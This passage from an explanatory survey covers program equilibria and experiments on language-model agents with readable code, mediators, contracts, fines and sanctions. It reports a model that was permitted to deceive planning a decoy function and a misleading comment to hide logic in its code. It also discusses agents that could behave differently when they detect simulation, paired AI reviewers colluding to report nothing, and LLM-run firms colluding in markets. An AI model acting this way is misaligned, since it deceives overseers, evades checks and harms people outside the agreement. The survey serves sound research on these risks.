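which is never more than 3 if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, always defecting earns only 1.4. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with each simulation standing in for the previous round. The numbers match too. In the repeated game, a single defection against tit for tat gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so tit for tat deters it if the discount factor is at least 2/3. In the program game, the probability of a further simulation, $1-\varepsilon$, plays the same role.

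Here is what each program earns on average in the cache game against four opponents:

| Program | Exact copy | Copy with an added comment | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle and prefer simulation because it responds the same way to any two programs that behave the same. Companies don't have to choose the same method for their programs to cooperate. If there were a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot, FairBot would cooperate, and Oesterheld's program would copy it or cooperate outright. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the two programs cooperate.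 *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) is about such pairings.

### Bad outcomes become stable too

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. Suppose a combination of policies gives every player at least its security level, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. The players can then all submit the same program, which contains this combination and a punishment for each player. If all the submitted programs match, each plays its part in the combination. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player to its security level. The combination is therefore a program equilibrium, and no program equilibrium gives any player less than its security level.

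As in repeated games, this allows very unequal outcomes. In a single round of the cache game, agent 2 might always cooperate while agent 1 tosses a coin. Agent 1 then averages 4 and agent 2 averages only 1.5, but agent 2 has no reason to switch because any other program would earn it at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because two programs that ignore each other's code and always defect are best responses to each other.

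Readable code can also help an extortionist. In the earlier example of a threat to destroy data, the target had to guess whether the threatener was bluffing. If the target sees in the threatener's code that the threat is binding, it does best to pay. The target no longer risks losing its data by mistaking a real threat for a bluff, but the extortion succeeds. A target whose code refuses all threats could prevent this if the threatener reads that code before choosing its own program. Both outcomes are program equilibria, so the companies still face an equilibrium selection problem.

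### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, researchers wrote the programs for these games by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could write them. They first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates.

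OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 87.6% of the strategies. Replacing the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered its accuracy only to 84.2%, so it wasn't relying mainly on familiar names. Mistral Small improved from 40.2% to 79.7% when prompted to reason step by step. Strategies that act at random were harder for models to predict.

These are good results for models from 2025, but FairBot's guarantee holds only if it never mistakes a defector for a cooperator. An agent that misreads one program in eight can't offer that guarantee, and an opponent could search for programs it misreads.

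In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and score 1 point for each coin they collect, but when a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. After each match, the models saw each other's programs and wrote new ones. Each of the ten runs had ten matches. Some models were told simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to mislead the opponent where it helped.

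All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative type, which lost some points to the other two but still did fairly well. The models allowed to deceive didn't score much more than their opponents. According to GPT-4o, which classified the programs, these models attempted exploitation the most and were the only type to use feints regularly.

In one Coin Game match, a model with permission to deceive noticed that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to add a decoy function and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved greedy rule. The final program predicted the opponent's move but contained neither the decoy nor the comment (the coding instructions forbade comments). The only disguise left was the bland function names, so a careful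 reader could have found the prediction step. The example shows that a model can plan to mislead readers of its code when told that it may, but not that models do this unprompted or that the deception would have worked.

It is also unclear how much readable code contributed to the cooperation in these games. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of play. The models themselves still read the previous program before writing the next one, and GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of later programs as showing no reaction to it.

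A further test with DeepSeek-V3 leaves the same doubt. Two models at a time independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. But the prompt also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, which would produce the same pattern without comparing code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria. Their evidence is a simulated population of three types of agent, in which types that score above average become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. The simulation shows which of these three types survive against each other. A program equilibrium also requires that no other program could do better,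 and they did not search for a program that could.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as an approximate interpreter. Given one agent's policy as code, o4-mini writes a policy for the other agent and revises it using error messages and scores. Then the agents swap roles. In three games where both agents receive the same payoff, this method quickly found the best outcome. In a harder game where two agents had to collect food together, the results were unstable and got worse in later steps.

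These tests don't show that readable code can sustain cooperation between agents with different interests, because the agents in them share all their payoffs and so have no reason to defect. The model also reads one policy's code while writing the other, but the finished policies don't read each other's code, so a later change to the first wouldn't trigger any response.

### How much do agents need to see?

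Companies rarely publish everything about their agents, so Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only a clue about their opponent, which gives a probability for each program it might be. The programs came from a library of eight, including FairBot, and played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A program cooperates if the clue gives a total probability of at least $\alpha$ to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them, so a higher $\alpha$ makes it more cautious. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the clue removes.

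Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and clues based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, there was an equilibrium with full cooperation, and every simulated population reached it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the clues came from the text of the code. With $\alpha = 1$, cooperation required full transparency.

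The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and are weak evidence about real agents. Some also depend on the answer assumed for the unsolved problem about proof lengths. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

Their theorem about *undetectable deviations* is more general. Suppose a player could replace any program with one that acts differently but gives the opponent the same clue. The opponent then can't reward or punish the change. If this is true of both players, the pure (non-random) program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the original game's pure Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Seeing a lot of an agent's code therefore doesn't help unless the visible part limits what the agent can do.

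### From short programs to trained networks

A trained network's weights are as easy to copy as a short program, but nobody can tell from reading them how the network will behave. Lin and colleagues point out that a modern network may have billions of weights and that very different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, a layer of ten units can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders without changing what the network does. An agent can still check whether another agent's weights exactly match its own, but the check fails after any update. FairBot would need a proof about what the network does, and no current method can provide one for a large language model in an open-ended setting.

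Simulation looks more promising, because an agent can run another's network without understanding it. But a deployed agent's action also depends on its prompt, memory and tools, so the simulation has to reproduce these too. If the agent can tell when it is being simulated, it can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real interaction. Duclaux and colleagues make this point about black-box tests, which detect a deviation only if the agent can't distinguish test inputs from real ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment by Hutter, in which agents that were transparent to each other still failed to learn to cooperate by trial and error.

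In Tennenholtz's model, the computer runs the same code that it shows to the other players. Real companies could publish one program and run another, or change the program after others have read it. If nobody can detect this, every deviation is undetectable, so the theorem applies and readable code adds nothing. Agents would need to verify which code is running, for example by using a computer that all the companies trust. If an agent combines a short program with a language model, the others would have to verify the model too, since they can learn very little from a program that leaves the decisions to the model.

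Even if these problems were solved, people outside the agreement could still be worse off. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers that promise to match their competitors' prices. A seller then gains no customers by cutting its price, and charging the monopoly price becomes the best policy for every seller, whatever the others do. The promise is a simple conditional program that supports cooperation among the sellers, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

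Safety methods that rely on agents checking each other face the same danger. Suppose two models review each other's work. Each is rewarded for reporting the other's mistakes, but would rather neither reported any than both did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which people want the models to defect, but two FairBots would cooperate and report nothing. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that developers control how much such agents can learn about each other. That would be difficult if the reviewers were copies of one model, because each could already predict much about the other from information about itself.

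## Can a mediator, a contract or a penalty make a better outcome stable?

Companies that can't verify each other's code can still change the game their agents play. They can appoint a mediator to coordinate the agents, sign contracts that move money between them, or set penalties for harmful actions. The agents must respond to payoffs as the designer of these measures expects, but nobody needs to understand how the agents work.

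### Choosing what to recommend

In the server game, a scheduler that privately tells each agent to dare or yield can earn the agents 5.25 each without a crash. A mediator can find this signal with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns under conditions that are also weighted sums. The unknowns here are the probabilities of the four outcomes. Let $\mu_{YD}$ be the probability that agent 1 yields and agent 2 dares, and so on. The highest total payoff is the maximum of

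$$12\mu_{YY} + 9\mu_{YD} + 9\mu_{DY}$$

subject to

$$\mu_{YY} \le 2\mu_{YD}, \quad \mu_{YY} \le 2\mu_{DY}, \quad 2\mu_{DD} \le \mu_{DY}, \quad 2\mu_{DD} \le \mu_{YD},$$

where the probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1. The first two conditions ensure that an agent told to yield does at least as well by obeying, and the last two do the same for an agent told to dare. The solution is 1/2 for (yield, yield) and 1/4 for each outcome in which one agent dares.

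The mediator can guard against small errors in the payoffs by requiring that obeying each recommendation beat disobeying it by some margin. A margin of 0.1 lowers each agent's average payoff only from 5.25 to about 5.20. The size of the program is a bigger obstacle, because it has one unknown for every joint action. With 30 agents and two actions each, it would have more than a billion unknowns, unless the game has a structure that allows a shorter description.

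The recommendations must also stay private, because an agent told to yield will dare if it learns that the other was told to yield too.

The mediator must also know the payoffs, and the companies may have reason to misreport them, because the conditions in the program create an incentive to obey the signal but not to report honestly. Suppose company 1 claims that its agent gets 3 instead of 2 when it yields to a daring agent. The program then gives probability 6/11 to (yield, yield), 3/11 to agent 1 daring alone and 2/11 to agent 2 daring alone. If agent 1 ignores the signal and always dares, it earns 7 whenever agent 2 yields, for an average of 5.73, and the server crashes two times in eleven.

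People seem to check whether following a recommendation would benefit them. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) describes an experiment in which people followed a third party's recommendations only if these came from a correlated equilibrium with higher payoffs than the available Nash equilibria.

### Norms as signals

A society can coordinate without a mediator if everyone reacts to the same events in a known way. At a four-way stop, for example, the driver who arrives first leaves first, and nobody gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. The economist Herbert Gintis therefore described social norms as choreographers of correlated equilibria, and *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) gives an account of how such norms can emerge. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020)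 uses this idea to help a robot work alongside a person. It models a norm as a probability distribution over Nash equilibria, and its norm favours letting whoever has the shortest clear path go first.

Because everyone sees who arrived first, such a norm can only select among Nash equilibria. If the agents in the server game let the first to arrive dare, and each arrives first half the time, each averages 4.5, compared with 5.25 under private recommendations. An unfair norm, such as "agent 2 always yields", is also just as stable as taking turns.

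*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) proposes correlated equilibria as one basis for cooperation between humans and future AI systems. A correlated equilibrium could help the two sides coordinate, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player does better by ignoring a recommendation to cooperate. Some norms instead identify what people should punish. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast describe law this way, with a shared institution classifying conduct as wrongful and people coordinating to punish it. Punishment changes the payoffs, so it can support cooperation where a recommendation alone can't.

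### Fines, contracts and delegation

Suppose the operator of the shared cache fines an agent $f$ for defecting and detects each defection with probability $q$. If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns an average of $5 - qf$ and cooperating earns 3. If the other defects, defecting earns $1 - qf$ and cooperating earns 0. Cooperation is therefore at least as good in both cases when

$$qf \ge 2.$$

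A fine of 4 is enough if the operator detects half of all defections, but the fine must be 20 if it detects one in ten. If no agent can pay more than 5, the operator must detect at least 40% of defections.

False alarms make large fines hurt cooperating agents too. If the operator also fines cooperating agents with probability $r$, the condition becomes $(q-r)f \ge 2$. For $q = 0.1$ and $r = 0.05$, the fine must be at least 40. At a fine of 40, each cooperating agent loses an average of 2 per round, which leaves it with 1, the same payoff as mutual defection without fines.

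A contract can achieve the same result without taking money from the pair. Suppose both companies agree that an agent that defects alone must pay the other 2.5. Each then earns 2.5 when only one defects, so each does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Since both cooperate, nobody has to pay. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves a general version for Markov games in which the agents observe the full state. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium in which they best-respond at each point of the game achieves the highest total payoff. The paper also reports experiments in which agents learned to use contracts through deep reinforcement learning, and introduces a training method that produced high total payoffs in several social dilemmas.

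A high total may still be divided unequally. If agent 1 can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in the cache game, it can propose that both agents cooperate and that agent 2 transfer almost 2 per round to agent 1. Agent 2 accepts because it would get only 1 without a contract, and agent 1 ends up with nearly 5.

Agents can also let a mediator choose for them. In the cache game, the mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for the one that delegates if the other doesn't. An agent is then never worse off for delegating. This works like Tennenholtz's exact-copy program, except that the agents need to know only the mediator's rule, not each other's code.

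*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these mechanisms with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. For contracts and delegation, each agent proposed terms and the group voted on them. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. The second column shows the result of a simulation in which models that score well become more common.

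| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation with changing partners | 0.23–0.32 | not calculated |
| Delegation to a mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so the theory does not explain why the mechanisms performed so differently. Some of the difference comes from weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14, more than the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

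Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, although the simulated populations moved away from it. The prompts specified what the models should maximise, so the experiment tests whether they can follow incentives, not whether a contract's payments would motivate a deployed agent.

### Steering agents that learn

Payments can also move agents from a bad equilibrium to a good one. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study a mediator that knows the game and assumes only that each agent's average regret shrinks towards 0. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a target equilibrium without randomness, the mediator pays agent $i$

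$$p_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if all agents play the target,} \\ 1 + \alpha & \text{if agent } i \text{ does but another does not,} \\ 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ does not.} \end{cases}$$

Take the two agents that are stuck with an old data format although a new one would earn them twice as much. These are an agent's payoffs, scaled so that the best outcome is worth 1:

| | Other uses old format | Other uses new format |
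|---|---|---|
| Old format | 0.5 | 0 |
| New format, no payments | 0 | 1 |
| New format, with payments | $1+\alpha$ | $1+\alpha$ |

With the payments, the new format is better for each agent whatever the other does, so agents with low regret must eventually use it. Once both do, the mediator pays each only $\alpha$ per round, and it can set a smaller $\alpha$ for a longer game.

If each agent's total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt T$, the theorem sets $\alpha$ to about $2.8/T^{1/4}$. For 10,000 rounds, it guarantees the new format in at least 72% of rounds, with an average payment of at most 0.57 per agent per round. For 100 million rounds, the figures are 97% and 0.057. The average payment becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows, but the limit on the total per agent rises from 5,700 to 5.7 million. No fixed total budget works for every group of low-regret learners, because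 some could keep using the old format until the mediator had spent it all.

The payments can shrink only because the target is already an equilibrium. A mediator would have to pay each agent at least 2 in every round to sustain cooperation in the cache game. The mediator may also need to send recommendations to steer agents to an equilibrium that uses randomness. With both payments and recommendations, it can steer them to any correlated equilibrium, and it can learn which one best serves its objective while the agents are learning.

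The mediator's task is harder in games with several moves if it sees only what the agents actually do. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this case no constant cap on the payment per round works for every game. Their method lets the cap grow, and the guaranteed average payment shrinks more slowly. The theorems also require a known limit on regret, which developers can't generally give for neural networks.

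### Written rules and enforced rules

An easier option is to tell agents what they may not do. Pierucci and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't count on agents to internalise such rules and should instead make compliance each agent's best response. In a companion paper, they tested this in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises.

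Two language models each ran a firm that could make two products, one of them at a lower cost. The models could not talk to each other, but they saw the recent history of the market and kept notes. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm leaving one product to the other. The researchers compared each firm's specialisation and each product's concentration with their values in Nash equilibrium, and graded every run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

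The study tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six pairings, including each model with itself, under three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally suspensions. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour.

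| Result over 90 runs per condition | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average grade for every pairing. The prohibition lowered the grade from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

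The experiment doesn't show that the fines caused the improvement. In the third condition, the prompt also told firms in every round whether they were under review, and it told firms with a record to diversify across products. A condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

The monitoring program also penalised specialisation and concentration, which also determine the grade, so firms could have switched to collusion that the grade doesn't measure. Suppose each product's price is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm makes one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If both firms produce 15% less of everything than in Nash equilibrium, prices rise from 63.3 to 68.8 and profits rise by about 9%. Specialisation and market shares don't change, so the grade is 0. The lower profits under sanctions suggest that this didn't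 happen on a large scale, but the fines may account for some of the drop. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

As in the cache game, their condition for deterrence is that the probability of a sanction times its size must be at least the gain from colluding. The program issued 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. There would have been little to punish if this condition had held and the firms had best-responded from the start, so either the expected penalty was too small at first, or the models did not respond to it until they had been penalized. A penalty that works only after several violations may come too late in a market where one round of collusion does serious harm.

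### Penalties during training

Developers can instead apply penalties while they train an agent, so that nobody has to fine it later. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, train a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$J(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda_e\, e(\pi) - \lambda_c\, c(\pi) - \lambda_x\, x(\pi).$$

Here $u$ is the agent's payoff, $e$ is how much a set of hostile opponents gains against it, $c$ is how often it colludes with a willing partner, and $x$ is the harm to others. The weights $\lambda$ differ between games. The penalties on $c$ and $x$ are included because a cartel can be an equilibrium, so training an agent to resist exploitation doesn't stop it from colluding.

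They trained Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B on five games, first on examples of expert play and then with this objective. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the hostile opponents' advantage over Qwen fell from 5.0 to 1.25, but their advantage over Gemma never fell below its starting value. In a simple form of poker, their advantage reached zero against both models. It had already reached zero against Gemma after training on the examples alone, and by the end of training it had risen to 0.85 against Qwen, higher than before training. A result of zero also applies only to the opponents in the set, and the Go experiments show how much a newly trained opponent can change it.

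It isn't clear that the penalties produced these gains. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those that score above average. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, the first is 1 above average and the second is 1 below. Subtracting a penalty of 2 from both doesn't change this, so the penalty has no effect. Arumugam and colleagues point this out and say they calculate the exploitation penalty separately for each attempt, but the algorithm printed in the paper subtracts the same penalty from every attempt against a given opponent. The paper doesn't include a comparison with training on the payoff alone, which would have shown whether the penalties helped, and none of its six performance measures tracks collusion separately.

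### Who controls the mediator?

A mediator can use the same linear program to harm the agents. Suppose the scheduler in the server game minimises their total payoff instead of maximising it. Each agent then dares alone with probability 2/5, and both dare, crashing the server, with probability 1/5. Each agent averages 3.6, and their total is lower than in any Nash equilibrium. Yet neither agent can gain by disobeying alone. An agent told to yield knows that the other will dare, and an agent told to dare earns 14/3 on average whether it obeys or not. In one of their proofs, Zhang and colleagues use a mediator whose objective is to minimise the players' welfare, and their steering method works for any objective the mediator has.

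Agents could escape a hostile mediator by ignoring it together, but that requires the coordination the mediator was supposed to provide. Limiting the mediator's power beforehand is safer. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the agents know the mediator's whole plan in advance, vote on it and may decline to delegate. Pierucci and colleagues publish the rules of their sanctions program and keep a permanent log of its actions, so that outsiders can check whether the program followed the rules. For a signal like the scheduler's, cryptographic protocols can let the agents draw their recommendations jointly, without a mediator. None of these measures protects people outside the agreement, such as the customers of colluding sellers, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

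## Do language-model agents play the equilibria of the games they are given?

Mediators, contracts and fines work only on agents that respond to payoffs. Researchers can test whether language models do by describing a whole game in a prompt. In experiments so far, a model's choice often depends on how the prompt describes the game, even when the payoffs stay the same.

### One game as a story and as a table

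*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each structured as a two-player game. In one, two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, and the prompt ranks the four outcomes in words, in the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of 15 models made one choice from each side, without communication, in effect playing against itself. The researchers counted how often the two choices gave the highest total payoff.

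In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. In Stag Hunt, players get the highest payoff if both choose a joint project, and a lower payoff from a safe option.

| Game | Is the best joint outcome a Nash equilibrium? | Average over 15 models | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | No | 47% | 98% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
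| Chicken | Sometimes | 77% | 92% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 36% (Qwen3 8B) |
| Battle of the Sexes | Yes | 47% | 68% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 23% (GPT-5 Nano) |
| Stag Hunt | Yes | 57% | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 8B) | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| All scenarios | | 61% | 87% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 33% (Qwen3 30B) |

When 13 of the models played 278 of the scenarios five more times, the overall average had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, so the differences between models are unlikely to be noise. These differences also don't follow general capability.

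The researchers then added numerical payoffs to the stories. Across 14 models, the share of Nash outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 points on average, and the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 points. That share fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family, but hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the prompt contained only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, the models played the Nash equilibrium 91% of the time on average.

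Most of these models can therefore find the dominant action, and their cooperation in the stories has some other cause. One possible cause is that a story about weapons or elections involves people who are not in the payoff table. In the written reasoning of four models, arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common when the outcome was the best one, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points more common when it wasn't. This is a correlation, and a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice.

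Best-responding can also lead to bad outcomes when models mispredict what the other player will do. Cobben and colleagues added messages or binding agreements to the prompt in a game of Chicken. When told that the other player would swerve, models often went straight, which is the best response to a player who swerves. But both players had the same assurance, so crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with agreements.

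### Ten rounds of competition

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied two games in which agents choose an amount. Their agents ran on Gemini Pro in separate sessions. In the first game, agents bid for shares of a resource and pay what they bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, agent 1's payoff is

$$\frac{2x_1}{x_1+x_2} - x_1.$$

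In Nash equilibrium both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource and earns 0.9.

The agents converged to the Nash equilibrium when prompted to maximise their payoff in the current round only. When prompted to maximise their total payoff over several rounds, they changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. They cooperated in the bidding game when a third prompt included an explanation that both agents gain by lowering their bids together, along with advice to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. In the three ten-round runs plotted in the paper, the agents approached the highest total payoff. This shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy given in its prompt, but it is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that such agents tend to cooperate when they have the chance.

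The second game is a Cournot market in which agent $i$ earns $x_i(15 - x_1 - x_2)$ from producing $x_i$. In Nash equilibrium, both agents produce 5 and earn 25 each. If both produced 3.75, each would earn about 28.1. In one run, both started at 5, agent 1 cut its output to 4 in round 2, and both were at 3.75 by round 5. In another test, the researchers made the opponent overproduce in round 6. The agent raised its own output to 5, then returned to 3.75 once the opponent cut back. Cooperation weakened near the end of the ten rounds, and the last move was an exact best response.

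Yao and colleagues describe these choices with a modified payoff, in which an agent adds $\theta$ times the other agent's payoff to its own (they also include a penalty for unequal outputs). A value of 0 gives the Nash equilibrium and a value of 1 gives the highest total. When agent 1 cut its output to 4 while its opponent produced 5, the implied value was

$$\theta = \frac{15 - 2\cdot 4 - 5}{5} = 0.4.$$

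They interpret a rising $\theta$ as growing trust. But an agent with no concern for the other's payoff would make the same move if it expected the concession to raise its own payoff later. The fall to $\theta = 0$ in the last round fits that explanation better than a fixed preference for cooperation.

With more than two agents, cooperation also required each agent to see the others' individual outputs. Agents that saw only the total behaved erratically, although only the total affects an agent's payoff.

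### Languages, roles and habits

Experiments with older models found that factors other than the payoffs influenced how agents played. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round games in English and Vietnamese, with 40 Prisoner's Dilemma games per setting. Some prompts gave the agents a selfish personality and others a cooperative one. In a three-player game, each agent could keep 10 points or contribute them to a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by $r$ and shared equally.

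Under selfish instructions, the three models contributed 0% to 2% of the time. Under cooperative ones, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both. Contributions also rose with $r$. Keeping the money is the dominant action at all three values of $r$ tested. However, a contribution of 10 returns $10r/3$ to the agent that makes it, so contributing loses 6.3 points at $r = 1.1$ but only 0.3 at $r = 2.9$, where it is close to a best response. The samples were small, at 6 to 10 runs per condition.

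*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) ran six language models from 2024 and 2025 through laboratory experiments previously done on people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player's next move would not depend on the last result, but such dependence was detectable in 63 of 126 model runs and in 36 of 90 people. The models were slower to adapt than people. Against a program that followed a simple fixed rule, people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost on average, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won.

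### A theorem that predicts convergence

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that language-model agents will nevertheless approach Nash play if they interact for long enough. "Zero-shot" here means without any extra training for the game. The agents play an endlessly repeated game in which they see every past action. Each agent starts with a finite list of policies that its opponent may be using, and a probability for each. It then repeats three steps:

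1. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the play so far.
2. It draws one policy from the list according to those probabilities.
3. It plays a best response to that policy, looking ahead over the rest of the game.

Kang considers the random draw more realistic than exact maximisation, because language models sample their outputs.

The first part of the argument is that the agent's forecasts improve. Suppose the agent initially gives the opponent's true policy a probability of $w$. Its forecast then gives any sequence of moves at least $w$ times that sequence's true probability. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the true policy by at most $\log(1/w)$ on average, which is about 2.3 for $w = 0.1$. This bound is the same however long the game lasts, so the forecasts can't stay bad forever.

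The second part limits the harm from responding to a single draw. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and probabilities $p_k$ for the policies on the list, the agent loses at most

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

which is the probability that two separate draws would differ. If the agent has narrowed the list to two policies with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, $D$ is 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. Accurate forecasts and near-best responses together give the theorem. With probability 1, there is some round after which play stays within $\varepsilon$ of the play in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

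This result has demanding assumptions and excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. Each agent must carry out the long-term plan it selects. Its list of possible opponent policies must contain the true one from the start, and the evidence must eventually rule out every policy on the list that would call for a different response. Because the opponent is learning too, its true policy is its whole learning procedure, including how it would react to every possible history. A list of simple rules such as tit for tat contains that policy only if the learning opponent behaves exactly like one of them. Kang claims to have verified only for a small list that the evidence separates the policies, and notes that the list in the software may be broader.

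Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, with 20 runs for each game and method. Every run lasted at least 200 rounds, and the scores cover rounds 190 to 200.

| Method | Actions that fit any listed equilibrium | Actions that fit a named cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an action directly, with reasoning switched off | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% in all five |
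| Predict the opponent's next move, then act | 100% in all five | 0% in all five |
| Draw a policy for the opponent, then plan ahead | 100% in all five | 99.5% to 100% |

The first test is easy to pass. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation pass it. For the second test, the prompt described a cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. The third method also relies on an added procedure that simulates candidate policies and picks the highest-scoring one. Its success is therefore much stronger evidence about a model with a planning tool and a shared target than about a model without them. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the third method's score on the cooperative test fell to between 73% and 79%.

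### Do the experiments contradict the theorem?

Cobben and colleagues' scenarios last one round, so the models have no history to learn from. Cooperation in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma departs from Nash equilibrium, but the theorem does not cover it. The theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors either.

The Cournot market is a closer case. In an endless version of that game, producing 3.75 each can itself be an equilibrium. An agent that cheats once earns about 31.6 instead of 28.1 and then 25 in every later round, so the threat of returning to the one-round equilibrium deters it if the discount factor is at least

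$$\frac{31.6-28.1}{31.6-25} \approx 0.53.$$

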